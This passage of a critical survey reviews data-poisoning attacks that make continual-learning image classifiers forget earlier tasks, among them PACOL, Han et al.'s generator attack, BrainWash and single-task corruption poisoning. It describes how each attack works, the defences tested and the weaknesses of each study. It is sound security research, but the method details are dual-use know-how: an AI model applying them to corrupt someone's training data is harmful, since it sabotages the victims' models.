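On the MNIST digits, the norm filter finds almost every flipped label when it discards 5% of the images, but it finds only 7.8% of *PACOL*'s poisoned images, barely better than chance. Flipped labels are easier to find because a zero labelled "one" lies far from the average one, whereas an altered image of a one has moved only slightly from where it started. MNIST has 12,665 training images of zeros and ones, so with 1% of them poisoned, the filter would discard about 630 images to find about ten of the roughly 126 that are poisoned.

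The one-class SVM does much better, and its results weaken the claim that the attack is stealthy. On Split CIFAR-10, it removes a third of the *PACOL* images with a 1% budget, about 34 times the rate of random removal. At both budgets in the table, it catches more *PACOL* images than flipped labels. Even on the digits, it catches nearly 14% of the *PACOL* images with a 1% budget. Geiping and colleagues found that filters did little better than random guessing against their own poison. The difference may come from the deep features. The network that supplies them learned the target task, so images altered to imitate that task's gradients could stand out to this network in particular.

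The choice of features matters as much as the choice of filter. When applied to the t-SNE map, the same SVM catches only 2.3% of the *PACOL* images on Split CIFAR-10, which is worse than chance. A defender who didn't know which attack to expect would have little basis for choosing the right combination of features and filter.

Liu and Ditzler also don't retrain the learners on the filtered data, so their tests measure detection but not how much accuracy the filters restore. Detection worked best on Split CIFAR-10, where 1% poison had lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points in the main experiment.

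Another defence tries to limit the influence of every example rather than find the bad ones. Geiping and colleagues tested differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients, and found that reducing the attack's success below 15% lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 20 points. A continual learner using this defence would lose that accuracy on every task.

### Training a network to produce the poison

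Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, pursue the same goal without imitating flipped labels. Their attacker trains a second network, the generator of the poison, which takes an image from the current task and outputs a perturbation of at most 0.2 per pixel. Training alternates between two stages:

1. A temporary copy of the learner trains on the poisoned images with the victim's own safeguard, EWC or SI, and the attacker records its parameters along the way.
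2. The attacker returns to each recorded setting, makes one trial update on the poisoned images, measures the copy's loss on the target task, and adjusts the generator to increase that loss.

The attacker thus measures the damage after an update instead of assuming that a matched gradient will cause it. If r is the gradient of the old loss and H its matrix of second derivatives, a trial update with gradient q and learning rate α changes the old loss by about

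−α (r · q) + (α² / 2) (q · Hq)

Just after the learner has mastered the target task, r is close to zero and the second term matters most. A trial update includes this curvature, which gradient matching leaves out. Unlike cosine matching, it also favours longer gradients when they do more harm.

Han and colleagues want the learner to keep performing well on the other earlier tasks, so that users keep trusting the model. They therefore subtract a distillation term, which penalizes the generator when the updated copy's outputs on those tasks differ from the original learner's. In an attack on task 1 of Permuted MNIST, EWC's BWT over tasks 2 to 4 was −7.2 points without this term and −2.0 with it, compared with −1.3 in the clean run.

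This attack requires more access than white-box *PACOL*. The attacker needs the trained classifier and the training data of every task, and must know the safeguard to simulate it. The generator alters every image in the final task, whereas *PACOL* alters at most 5% of the images in two tasks, and its ε is at least twice that of *PACOL*. Han and colleagues include random noise of the same budget and an unprotected network, two of the baselines that *PACOL* lacks. The table shows final accuracy on whichever task the attacker targets.

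| Benchmark and learner | Target | Clean (%) | Noise (%) | Attack (%) | Unprotected, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, EWC | Task 1 | 90.3 | 86.6 | 60.1 | 80.6 |
| Permuted MNIST, EWC | Task 2 | 94.9 | 93.6 | 56.3 | 88.2 |
| Permuted MNIST, SI | Task 1 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 51.9 | 80.6 |
| Permuted MNIST, SI | Task 2 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 56.2 | 88.2 |
| Split MNIST, EWC | Task 1 | 43.2 | 41.3 | 38.3 | 40.2 |
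| Split MNIST, EWC | Task 2 | 74.2 | 64.6 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| Split MNIST, SI | Task 1 | 47.9 | 46.4 | 39.4 | 40.2 |
| Split MNIST, SI | Task 2 | 82.4 | 79.2 | 77.7 | 59.0 |

On Permuted MNIST, the attack lowers accuracy on the target task by 27 to 40 points more than random noise does. The target task ends at least 20 points below its score in the unprotected network, so the poison does more than cancel the safeguard. Accuracy on the current task stays around 96%, against 97% in the clean runs. Han and colleagues regard current-task accuracy as the only figure an engineer can check before releasing a model that keeps no old data. But an engineer who kept a small test set from each task would notice the attack immediately.

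The results on Split MNIST are much weaker. The attack beats noise by between 1.5 and 9 points, and Han and colleagues give no error margins. The learners also perform poorly without an attack. EWC scores only three points above the unprotected network on task 1 and ends at 13% on task 3. Attacks on one task also raised or lowered accuracy on others by ten points or more, which Han and colleagues attribute to visual features that the digits share. The clear evidence for their method therefore comes from one benchmark, in which each task scrambles the pixels differently and the tasks share few such features.

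*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) objects that attacks like these are unrealistic because the attacker needs the trained model and data from several tasks. Its comparison lists *PACOL* among the attacks that need the model, but only the white-box version does. The objection about data applies to every version of *PACOL* and even more to Han and colleagues' attack. However, an attacker who has the model may be able to reconstruct the old data from it, as *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) does.

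## 2023–2024: causing forgetting without the old data

BrainWash makes a learner forget tasks whose data the attacker has never seen. Even the weakest attacker in *PACOL* needs enough examples of the target task to train a surrogate network on it. Abbasi and colleagues released BrainWash as a preprint in 2023 and presented it at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2024. The BrainWash attacker has the learner's current parameters and the data for the learner's next task, and can change each pixel of those images by up to ε while leaving the labels correct. The attacker doesn't know which safeguard the learner uses or how strong it is.

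BrainWash attacks all the earlier tasks, so BWT, which averages over them, is a reasonable measure of its damage. In most of the experiments, the tasks share the body of the network, or backbone, and each task has its own output layer, or head. The tests are task-incremental, so the learner uses the correct head for each task. Training on a new task doesn't change the old heads, so the poison can only cause forgetting by changing the backbone.

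### Recovering stand-ins from the model

The attacker first uses model inversion, a search for inputs that make a trained network produce a chosen output. Each old head has one output per class, so the attacker can tell how many classes that task had. The attacker picks a class at random, keeps the network's parameters fixed, and adjusts the pixels of an image until the head assigns that class a high probability. Repeating this for many images and every old head gives a stand-in data set for each earlier task.

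A high probability is not enough by itself, because a network maps many different images to the same output, and most of them look nothing like the training data. Abbasi and colleagues adapt a method by Yin and colleagues that adds three terms to the loss:

- a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the image smoother;
- a penalty on the overall size of the pixel values;
- a penalty on the mismatch between the images' internal statistics and those stored in the network.

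The stored statistics come from batch normalization layers, which many image networks contain. During training, such a layer normalizes the values passing through it using each batch's mean and variance, and it keeps running averages of both for use at test time. The attacker adjusts the stand-ins until they produce a similar mean and variance in these layers.

In a continual learner, these averages may come from the wrong task. Under the usual settings, each new batch contributes 10% of the running average, so less than 1% of the old value remains after 50 batches. Unless the learner freezes them, the averages just before task 10 come from task 9 and contain almost no information about task 1. This probably matters little in these experiments, where all the tasks come from one collection of photographs.

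Poison computed with crude stand-ins for the old data caused about as much forgetting as poison computed with the real data. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with EWC used to limit forgetting, the learner forgot 5.2 points when the last task was clean, 28.2 when the poison was computed with real data from the old tasks, and 28.8 when it was computed with stand-ins. Without the three extra terms, the stand-ins still caused 23.6 points of forgetting. Abbasi and colleagues give no error margins, so the 0.6-point difference does not show that stand-ins work better than real data.

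The attacker uses the stand-ins only to estimate how the losses on old tasks change as the backbone changes. Even an unrecognizable image can work for this if it strongly activates the features an old head relies on. Deleting old data therefore offers little protection once the attacker has the model. The experiment lacks a control in which the attacker labels random images with the old heads' predictions and uses those as stand-ins. If that worked nearly as well, the attacker could skip inversion.

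### The bilevel problem

The attacker's next problem has two levels. At the inner level, the learner trains on the altered images and arrives at backbone parameters θ̃(δ), which depend on the perturbations δ. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the perturbations so that these parameters do as badly as possible on the stand-ins:

maximize L_old(θ̃(δ)), with every pixel change between −ε and ε,

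where θ̃(δ) minimizes L_new(θ, x + δ)

L_old is the total loss on the stand-ins, computed through the old heads. L_new is the loss on the altered current images x + δ with their correct labels. Since the attacker doesn't know the safeguard, the inner level is plain fine-tuning from the learner's current parameters, with no penalty.

An exact solution is infeasible. To improve a pixel, the attacker must know how a small change to it would alter the final parameters, and that effect depends on every training update. A CIFAR-100 task with ten classes has 5,000 images, or about 15 million pixel values. With the experiments' batch size of 16, one pass over the images takes 313 updates. ResNet-18, the network used in most of the experiments, has about 11 million parameters, so storing them at every update in that pass would take about 14 gigabytes. The attacker would also have to repeat the training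 run after each adjustment of the pixels.

Abbasi and colleagues replace the training run with a single update:

θ̃(δ) ≈ θ* − α g(δ)

where θ* is the current backbone, g(δ) is the gradient of the loss on the altered images, and α is the learning rate. The attacker then repeats four steps:

1. Reset the backbone to θ* and give the current task a new head with random parameters.
2. Make one training update on the altered images.
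3. Measure the loss on the stand-ins after the update.
4. Compute how that loss depends on each pixel, by differentiating through the update, and change the pixels to increase it without exceeding ε.

Step 1 uses a new random head so that the perturbations don't depend on one initialization, since the attacker can't predict how the real learner will initialize its head.

A model with one parameter shows why one update can be enough to guide the attack. Suppose the old loss is θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, and the loss on the current data is (θ − m)²/2, which is lowest at θ = m. The attacker can influence m by altering the current data. Starting from 0, full training moves the parameter to m and raises the old loss by m²/2. One update with a learning rate of 0.1 moves it only to 0.1m and raises the old loss by 0.005m². The increase after one update is a hundred times smaller, but both increases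 grow with the size of m, so an attacker who maximizes one also maximizes the other.

In a deep network, the best perturbation for one step need not be the best for a whole run. Han and colleagues also judge their poison by a trial update, but they make it from parameter settings recorded throughout a simulated run. BrainWash always makes it from θ*, which tunes the perturbations to the beginning of training, so they may not push the backbone in a harmful direction once it has moved. Abbasi and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the error of such approximations falls exponentially with the number of unrolled steps, but they use one step in every experiment.

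### Reckless and cautious attackers

The attack described so far ignores accuracy on the current task. Abbasi and colleagues call this attacker reckless, and have in mind a victim who deploys the model without checking its performance. Their cautious attacker expects the victim to test the model on the new task, and so maximizes

L_old(θ̃(δ)) − η · L_clean(θ̃(δ))

where L_clean is the loss on the unaltered images of the current task and η sets how much the attacker cares about it. The trained model should then classify clean images from the new task correctly while it fails on the old ones.

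The one-step approximation probably works badly for this second term. After one update, a randomly initialized ten-class head is still close to guessing, so its loss is a poor guide to its accuracy after full training, which is what the victim will look at.

### How much the learners forget

Abbasi and colleagues split three image datasets into tasks of ten classes each, giving ten tasks for CIFAR-100, ten for miniImageNet and twenty for tinyImageNet. The attacker poisoned every image in the last task. Besides EWC, the safeguards were MAS, RWALK, AFEC and ANCL. MAS bases a parameter's importance on how strongly it affects the network's outputs, and RWALK combines importance estimates like those of EWC and SI. AFEC and ANCL, which are newer, hold parameters less tightly to their old values so that new tasks are easier to learn. Each learner used the penalty strength that, on clean data, best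 balanced performance on old and new tasks.

The table gives BWT in points on CIFAR-100. The noise control adds uniform random noise between −ε and ε to the last task's images.

| Safeguard | Clean | Noise, ε = 0.1 | Cautious, ε = 0.1 | Reckless, ε = 0.1 | Noise, ε = 0.3 | Cautious, ε = 0.3 | Reckless, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | −5.2 | −5.1 | −9.5 | −12.6 | −12.2 | −24.7 | −29.1 |
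| MAS | −1.8 | −1.8 | −5.8 | −6.4 | −9.6 | −22.8 | −17.9 |
| RWALK | −6.0 | −5.1 | −16.3 | −14.5 | −25.5 | −32.5 | −21.6 |
| AFEC | −2.9 | −3.6 | −7.9 | −8.8 | −14.4 | −24.2 | −24.6 |
| ANCL | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −6.2 | −30.4 |

Averaging over all 15 combinations of safeguard and collection gives a steadier picture, and shows what happens to the current task:

| Last task | Average BWT (points) | Average accuracy on the last task (%) |
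|---|---|---|
| Clean | −3.6 | 62.1 |
| Noise, ε = 0.1 | −3.7 | 61.3 |
| Cautious, ε = 0.1 | −11.2 | 47.4 |
| Reckless, ε = 0.1 | −14.2 | 40.8 |
| Noise, ε = 0.3 | −13.7 | 49.0 |
| Cautious, ε = 0.3 | −24.4 | 34.9 |
| Reckless, ε = 0.3 | −27.1 | 26.9 |

The smaller budget, ε = 0.1, gives the better evidence because random noise barely affects forgetting. At this budget, the reckless attack causes more forgetting than noise in all 15 combinations, by 3 to 23 points. The largest gaps are on miniImageNet, where EWC's BWT is −1.5 with noise and −23.1 under attack.

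At ε = 0.3, noise alone adds about 10 points of forgetting to the clean runs, and the reckless attack adds another 13.

The experiments do not include a network without a safeguard, so they cannot show whether the poison cancels the benefit of EWC or the other methods.

### Where random noise does more harm

Noise causes more forgetting than the reckless attack in only one case, RWALK on CIFAR-100, where BWT at ε = 0.3 is −25.5 with noise and −21.6 under attack. On the other two datasets, the attack lowers RWALK's BWT by only 4 or 5 points more than noise does, so RWALK seems unusually sensitive to any large disturbance of the images.

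The exception may also be an error in the table. A reckless attacker should cause at least as much forgetting as a cautious one and leave lower accuracy on the current task. For RWALK on CIFAR-100, the reverse is true on both measures at both budgets. At ε = 0.3, the cautious attack gives a BWT of −32.5 with 47.0% accuracy on the last task, and the reckless attack gives −21.6 with 53.5%. If the two sets of results were swapped, noise would no longer beat the reckless attack. But the same numbers appear in the preprint and the conference paper, and chance could also explain the pattern. Across all experiments, the cautious attack causes more forgetting than the reckless one in 9 of 30 comparisons, which suggests that differences of a few points between single runs mean little.

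The noise control is also weaker than it looks. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a typical size of about 0.58ε, whereas an optimized perturbation usually pushes most pixels close to the limit, which would make its typical size nearly ε. Random noise that took only the values −ε and ε would be a fairer match. This doesn't undermine the results at ε = 0.1, because uniform noise at ε = 0.3 has a typical size of 0.17, larger than any perturbation within a budget of 0.1 can have, but causes slightly less forgetting on average than the reckless attack at 0.1. At ε = 0.3, however, some of the attack's 13-point advantage may come from size alone.

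Batch normalization may explain why noise does so much harm. Its running averages adapt to the noisy images during training. Photographs are mostly smooth, so filters that respond to differences between neighbouring pixels produce much more varied outputs when every pixel carries independent noise. The learner would then rescale clean images from an old task with averages that no longer fit. EWC's penalty doesn't cover these averages because gradient descent doesn't update them. If this accounts for much of the damage, a defender could repair it by recomputing the averages on clean images. Abbasi and colleagues do not test this.

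### Whether anyone would notice

On a 0 to 1 scale, an ε of 0.1 lets each pixel value move up or down by as much as about 25 of 255 brightness steps, and 0.3 allows about 76. Both budgets exceed the 0.007 that Goodfellow and colleagues used to fool an ImageNet classifier and the roughly 0.06 used on color photographs in the *PACOL* experiments. Abbasi and colleagues say that the limit keeps the noise inconspicuous, but they report no test with human reviewers. At ε = 0.3, a reviewer would probably notice heavy speckle in every image of the task. At 0.1, the speckle would be fainter but probably still visible in skies and other smooth areas.

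The drop in accuracy on the current task also reveals the attack. With EWC on CIFAR-100, the reckless attack lowers this accuracy from 68.3% in the clean run to 51.0% at ε = 0.1 and 25.5% at ε = 0.3 (guessing would score 10%). The cautious attack keeps current-task accuracy higher in 25 of 30 comparisons, but the drop is still large. In the same setting, accuracy falls to 58.8% at ε = 0.1 and 42.2% at ε = 0.3. Averaged over all the learners, the cautious attack at ε = 0.1 lowers current-task accuracy by 15 points while causing about 8 points of forgetting.

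An engineer has no clean run to compare with, so they might blame a ten-point drop in accuracy on a difficult task. The attack is hardest to notice for MAS on CIFAR-100, where the cautious version at ε = 0.1 lowers accuracy on the last task by only 1.2 points, while BWT falls from −1.8 to −5.8. Han and colleagues' attack on Permuted MNIST caused far more forgetting with a similarly small effect on the current task, but their attacker had the training data for every task, and digits are much easier to learn than photographs.

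### Comparison with poisons that ignore the old tasks

For the conference version, Abbasi and colleagues compared BrainWash with three earlier poisoning methods not designed for continual learners. The results below are for EWC on CIFAR-100 and include noise and the cautious attack at ε = 0.3 from the main experiments.

| Last task | BWT (points) | Accuracy on the last task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −5.2 | 68.3 |
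| Noise | −12.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepConfuse | −19.4 | 10.0 |
| Unlearnable Examples | −21.4 | 3.7 |
| MetaPoison | −22.9 | 35.3 |
| BrainWash, cautious | −24.7 | 42.2 |
| BrainWash, reckless | −29.1 | 25.5 |

BrainWash takes its approximation of the training run from MetaPoison, the most closely related method. Although MetaPoison's objective does not include the old tasks, the method causes 18 points more forgetting than clean data. BrainWash's reckless attack causes 6 points more than MetaPoison. The paper does not state whether all the methods had the same budget. If they did, about a quarter of BrainWash's damage in this setting comes from its use of the stand-ins, and a strong general-purpose poison would also cause the rest.

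BrainWash's cautious attack is more convincing than its reckless one because it causes more forgetting than any of the three earlier methods while also leaving higher accuracy on the current task.

An attacker can also target the network's internal features. Rahimi's (2024) dissertation, *Exploring continual learning for robust memory efficient solutions and adversarial challenges*, describes a poison that makes features as dissimilar as possible in deep layers while keeping them similar in shallow ones. The abstract gives no accuracy figures.

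### How the damage depends on the setting

The main results are for an attacker who controls a task's entire data set. Abbasi and colleagues also varied the injection rate, on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks. The rate is a share of the data from all five tasks, so 20% is every image in the last task and 2% is 1,000 images, a tenth of that task. Forgetting increased with both the rate and ε, and they report that low rates still worked. The *PACOL* attacker alters at most 5% of the images in each of two tasks, so the main results for the two attacks are not comparable.

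In another test, they split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes and poisoned the tenth, fifteenth or twentieth:

| Poisoned task | Clean forgetting (points) | Forgetting under attack (points) | Difference (points) | Earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1.4 | 17.5 | 16.1 | 9 |
| 15th | 2.2 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 14 |
| 20th | 2.2 | 14.0 | 11.9 | 19 |

Abbasi and colleagues attribute the decline to the injection rate, because one poisoned task is 10% of the data after ten tasks but only 5% after twenty. This explanation is doubtful because EWC does not retrain on old data, so the poison makes up 100% of what the learner trains on in both cases. The same 2,500 poisoned images also did more total damage at task 20, but the average loss was smaller because the damage was spread over twice as many tasks. Multiplying each difference by the number of earlier tasks gives a total loss of about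 145 accuracy points at task 10 and 226 at task 20.

The choice of network matters more than Abbasi and colleagues suggest. To show that the attack does not depend on the architecture, they repeated one experiment with a RegNetX network and ANCL as the safeguard. The attack lowered BWT from −7.0 to −17.6, or about 11 points, on RegNetX and from −0.1 to −30.4, almost three times as much, on ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 figure is unusually low for ANCL, whose BWT under the same attack is −14.1 on miniImageNet and −16.0 on tinyImageNet. Abbasi and colleagues single out ANCL as one of the two most resistant safeguards on miniImageNet.

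### Replay learners

The preprint covers only regularization-based learners. The conference version adds two that replay stored examples, experience replay (ER) and a variant called ER-ACE. Both had a memory of 1,000 examples and a single head, so by the end they had to choose among all 100 CIFAR-100 classes. The attacker was reckless, with an ε of 0.3, and either built stand-ins for the old examples by inversion or took real ones from the memory.

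| Last task | BWT, ER (points) | BWT, ER-ACE (points) | Last-task accuracy, ER (%) | Last-task accuracy, ER-ACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −18.9 | −9.8 | 71.2 | 80.1 |
| Attack with stand-ins | −23.1 | −16.6 | 53.8 | 55.1 |
| Attack with read access to the memory | −27.7 | −17.0 | 49.5 | 55.9 |

With stand-ins, the attack adds 4 points of forgetting to ER and 7 to ER-ACE. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that BrainWash remains effective against replay, but the table has no noise control. Noise at this budget added 3.5 to 19.5 points to the regularization-based learners on the same images, so the attacker's calculations may have contributed nothing to these increases. The attack has a stronger effect on ER, adding 9 points, when the attacker reads the memory.

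Replay should weaken this attack, because the learner keeps training on correctly labelled old examples while it learns the poisoned task, and this corrects the backbone whenever the loss on those examples rises. The attacker's trial update does not include that correction. It also omits EWC's penalty, but the penalty only resists movement away from the old parameters, whereas replay responds directly to the loss on old examples.

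### Stronger penalties as a defence

A parameter that hardly moves can't cause much forgetting, so a learner might try to resist poison by increasing the penalty strength λ. The one-parameter model shows what this achieves. The old loss is again θ²/2 and the current loss (θ − m)²/2, and the penalty is cθ²/2, where c is its strength relative to the new task's loss. The sum of the current loss and the penalty is lowest where (θ − m) + cθ = 0, so the learned value is

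θ = m / (1 + c)

and the old loss rises by m² / (2(1 + c)²). Suppose that clean data would lead the parameter to m = 1 and that poison moves m to 3.

| Penalty strength c | Learned value, clean | Learned value, poisoned | Rise in old loss, clean | Rise in old loss, poisoned | Progress toward the clean optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 50% |
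| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 20% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 10% |

Raising m from 1 to 3 multiplies the damage by nine for any value of c. A larger c reduces the absolute damage, but it also reduces how much the learner learns from clean tasks. Bringing the poisoned damage down to the clean level at c = 1 would require raising c to 5. The learner would then cover only a sixth of the distance to a clean task's optimum, instead of half.

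The model also shows why the attacker does not need to know λ. The value of m that does the most harm without a penalty also does the most harm at every c, so the attacker can choose m as if the learner were unprotected.

Abbasi and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-100 with EWC, using one value of λ for all ten tasks in each run. BrainWash increased forgetting at every value they tried, including 500,000, which worked best on a clean sequence. Higher values weakened the attack only slightly and considerably lowered the learner's overall accuracy. The slight improvement may also overstate the protection, because a learner too rigid to learn the earlier tasks well has less accuracy to lose on them.

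In a real network, the attacker has two further advantages that the simple model leaves out. First, EWC assigns no importance to some parameters, including those through which Umer and Polikar's trigger acts, so their c stays at zero however high λ is. Second, c depends on the data, because it measures the penalty relative to the new task's loss. If poison makes that loss three times as steep, a c of 3 falls to 1, the learned value doubles from m/4 to m/2, and the damage quadruples without any change in m.

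### Getting hold of the model

BrainWash doesn't need old data, but it still needs the trained model. Of the earlier attacks Pawlak and colleagues compare, they list only BrainWash as combining access to a single task's data with access to the trained model, so their objection to model access still applies. The timing is also demanding, because the attacker must copy the parameters after the learner finishes one task, obtain the complete data for the next, and replace the images before training begins.

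How likely this is depends on the product. Abbasi and colleagues give the example of a home robot that keeps learning in a new house. Someone who bought the same robot would have the factory model, but not the version adapted to another person's house. The attack is easier to imagine against a developer who publishes a model's parameters and later trains them further on public data. Abbasi and colleagues mention large models that developers update with new web data as a reason to study the problem, although all their experiments use small image classifiers.

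In each experiment, the attacker also has an exact copy of the victim's parameters. If the copy were one task out of date, the trial update would start from the wrong parameters, and the copy would have no head from which to build stand-ins for the newest task. An attacker with a surrogate network would also face the poor transfer between architectures that Geiping and colleagues found. BrainWash has no grey-box or black-box version like PACOL's, so it is unknown how much forgetting an attacker could cause with an imperfect copy.

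## 2025–2026: poisoning one task without access to the model

An attacker who supplies the data for just one task can make a continual learner forget earlier tasks without seeing the model. Pawlak and colleagues showed this in a 2025 preprint, which was published in the 2026 proceedings of the Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents. BrainWash requires an exact copy of the learner's parameters, but in the setting they call single-task poisoning, the attacker has no copy, knows nothing about the tasks before or after, and doesn't know when the learner will use the data. They imagine the victim as a developer who gets data for different tasks from different providers, one of whom is malicious.

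### Blurring a task's images

Without a model, the attacker can't compute gradients, so Pawlak and colleagues use ready-made image corruptions. Researchers normally apply these to test images, to see how well a trained classifier copes with poor picture quality. They include blur, random noise, low contrast, pixelation and heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The labels stay correct. There are four versions of the attack:

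- BASE applies one corruption to every image in the task.
- BAIT applies one corruption to every image in half of the task's classes and leaves the other half clean.
- MULTIBASE divides five corruptions among all the classes.
- MULTIBAIT divides five corruptions among half of the classes.

The single-corruption results below are for Gaussian blur. These attacks don't aim the corruption at the old tasks, so they are closer to the noise controls in earlier studies than to the attacks those studies tested. The same damage might also happen by accident, for instance if a camera were out of focus for a week.

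Most of the experiments use Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a learner that stores no examples. LwF saves a copy of the network before training on a new task. During training, it runs the new task's images through both networks and penalizes the one being trained when its scores for old classes differ from the saved copy's. Pawlak and colleagues also test EWC and LwM, a variant of LwF that gives almost the same results. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and poison the third. The first CIFAR-100 task has 50 classes and the other five have ten each, while the first Tiny ImageNet task has 100 classes and the others have 20 each. On both datasets, they poison the fourth task.

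### Why blur can erase old classes

All these tests are class-incremental, whereas most earlier poisoning experiments, including the main ones on BrainWash, gave the learner the task's identity. This difference matters greatly for BAIT.

Suppose the poisoned task teaches two classes, deer and dog, and every deer photograph is blurred while every dog photograph is sharp. The network can separate the classes by sharpness alone, for example by adding 3 to the dog score of any sharp image. Before training on this task, it gave a clean, sharp photograph of an airplane, a class from an earlier task, a score of 4 for airplane and 2 for dog. The dog score is now 5, so the network classifies the photograph as a dog. If the network were given the task each image belongs to, it would compare the airplane score only with the score of the other class in that task, and the higher dog score would make no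 difference.

The errors that Pawlak and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 fit this account. After a BAIT attack, the network almost never predicted the class whose training images were blurred and predicted the other class in that task far too often. Plots of the network's outputs showed small shifts between classes and no general collapse.

BASE offers no such shortcut within the task, but it may weaken the safeguard itself. LwF compares the old and new networks only on the current task's images. If these are all blurred, the penalty does little to stop the network from changing how it responds to fine detail, which the old classes may depend on. Batch normalization could add to the forgetting, as it may have with the noise in the BrainWash experiments.

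### Losses before and after the poisoned task

The table gives LwF's accuracy on clean test images after the whole task sequence, averaged over five runs. The figures for earlier tasks on CIFAR-100 under attack can be calculated from the other columns because the overall average weights every task equally.

| Benchmark | Attack | Earlier tasks (%) | Poisoned task (%) | Later tasks (%) | All tasks (%) |
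|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | BASE | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | BAIT | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 30.6 | 61.7 | 69.7 | 48.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BASE | 17.3 | 45.5 | 68.6 | 39.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | BAIT | 23.5 | 44.3 | 62.3 | 39.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | None | 23.0 | 47.3 | 65.9 | 41.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | BASE | 12.5 | 23.3 | 58.6 | 29.7 |
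| Tiny ImageNet | BAIT | 17.5 | 33.9 | 62.0 | 35.1 |

On CIFAR-10, BAIT lowers accuracy on the earlier tasks by 18.5 points and on the later ones by 13.7, although it corrupts only one class in ten. It does more harm there than BASE while corrupting half as many images. Pawlak and colleagues conclude that BAIT is the stronger attack, but BASE does more harm to earlier tasks on CIFAR-100 and more harm everywhere on Tiny ImageNet. This is possibly because sharpness is enough to identify the class when a task has only two. With ten or twenty classes, it rules out only half of them, and the network still has to learn what the images show.

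Using several corruptions at once usually weakened the attack. MULTIBASE lowered LwF's accuracy on earlier CIFAR-100 tasks by 3.2 points, compared with about 13 for BASE. However, it lowered accuracy on later tasks slightly more than BASE did, by 3.6 points compared with 1.1.

The results for EWC are much less alarming, mainly because EWC works badly here even without an attack. Without one, it ends at 18.2% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, and BASE leaves it at 18.6%. On CIFAR-100, one attack cut its accuracy on earlier tasks from 27.8% to 15.2% by the end of the poisoned task. But after two more clean tasks, the unattacked learner had fallen to 17.8% and every attacked learner finished within about a point of that, so the poison only sped up forgetting that would have happened anyway.

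Two controls indicate that the damage to other tasks depends on training without old data. When Pawlak and colleagues trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 at once, blurring the same two classes cut accuracy on those classes from 93.6% to 0.1% and left the other classes unharmed. In a continual learner with 2,000 stored images, accuracy on the poisoned task fell from 74.8% to zero, while accuracy on earlier tasks was 73.9% in the clean run and 74.7% under BASE.

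That zero is worse than LwF's 39.9%. A learner with a memory trains on sharp images of the old classes alongside blurred images of the new ones, so it learns to treat blur as a reliable sign of a new class and never assigns a sharp test image to one. Replay still protected the other tasks. In these runs, the memory held only clean images when the poisoned task began, a guarantee that Pawlak and colleagues call unrealistic.

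They did not test a network that lacked both a memory and a safeguard, so their results can't show how much of LwF's benefit the poison removes.

### How much of the task the attacker needs

The attack is much weaker if some images in the targeted classes stay clean. Blurring every image in half the classes of a ten-class task (5% of CIFAR-100) worked, but blurring 80% of those images (4% of CIFAR-100) did much less. With a fifth of the images still sharp, blur no longer predicts the class perfectly, so learning the images' content again helps the network classify them. The corruption must also be fairly severe. At the lowest level, it acted like ordinary data augmentation and slightly affected only the poisoned task.

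Strengthening LwF's penalty on forgetting shifted the loss toward earlier tasks, because a learner that retains more of them has more to lose. When Pawlak and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 1 to 10, the drop on earlier tasks grew from 3.1 points to 7.1, and the drop on later tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4.

Poisoning the first task did the most damage to later training. Pawlak and colleagues consider this a minor threat, because developers usually have more control over a model's initial training than over later updates.

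### Failing to learn is different from forgetting

Lower accuracy on the earlier tasks in these experiments is clearly forgetting. The clean and attacked learners had the same training up to the poisoned task, so any difference in their accuracy must have arisen after that point.

The losses on later tasks are harder to interpret. The learner may never have learned those tasks properly, or it may have learned them and then forgotten them while training on still later ones. It may also know them but assign their images to the class that BAIT makes it predict too often. Distinguishing these explanations requires each later task's accuracy just after training on it, and a second score measured with the learner told which task each image belongs to. Pawlak and colleagues' tables report results on later tasks only at the end of the sequence.

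In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) measure accuracy immediately after the learner trains on the attacked task, which they call the victim. They claim to be the first to study attacks on a learner's ability to learn new tasks, though Pawlak and colleagues examined later tasks in 2025. Kluss and Bunzel's learners all retain something from earlier tasks. ER-ACE and iCaRL store examples, while Dynamically Expandable Representation adds a new feature extractor for each task and freezes the old ones. Each task is a single class from CIFAR-10 or MNIST.

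Two of their six attacks need no access to the model:

- Label-Exchange gives all the images in one task the label of a later task. The learner then meets the real images of that later class after it has already learned the label for something else. Accuracy on the later class fell by up to 40 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 62 on MNIST.
- Full-Tensor-Exchange keeps the labels of the current task but replaces its images with those of a later one. On CIFAR-10, it increased forgetting by up to about 25 points, but for Dynamically Expandable Representation it barely affected learning of the later class.

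These attackers know more than a single-task poisoner, because they need the labels or images of a future task. They also corrupt the whole task in a way that anyone comparing images with labels would notice. For Full-Tensor-Exchange, Kluss and Bunzel report forgetting on the poisoned class, which doesn't show that the attack erased a skill learned from clean data.

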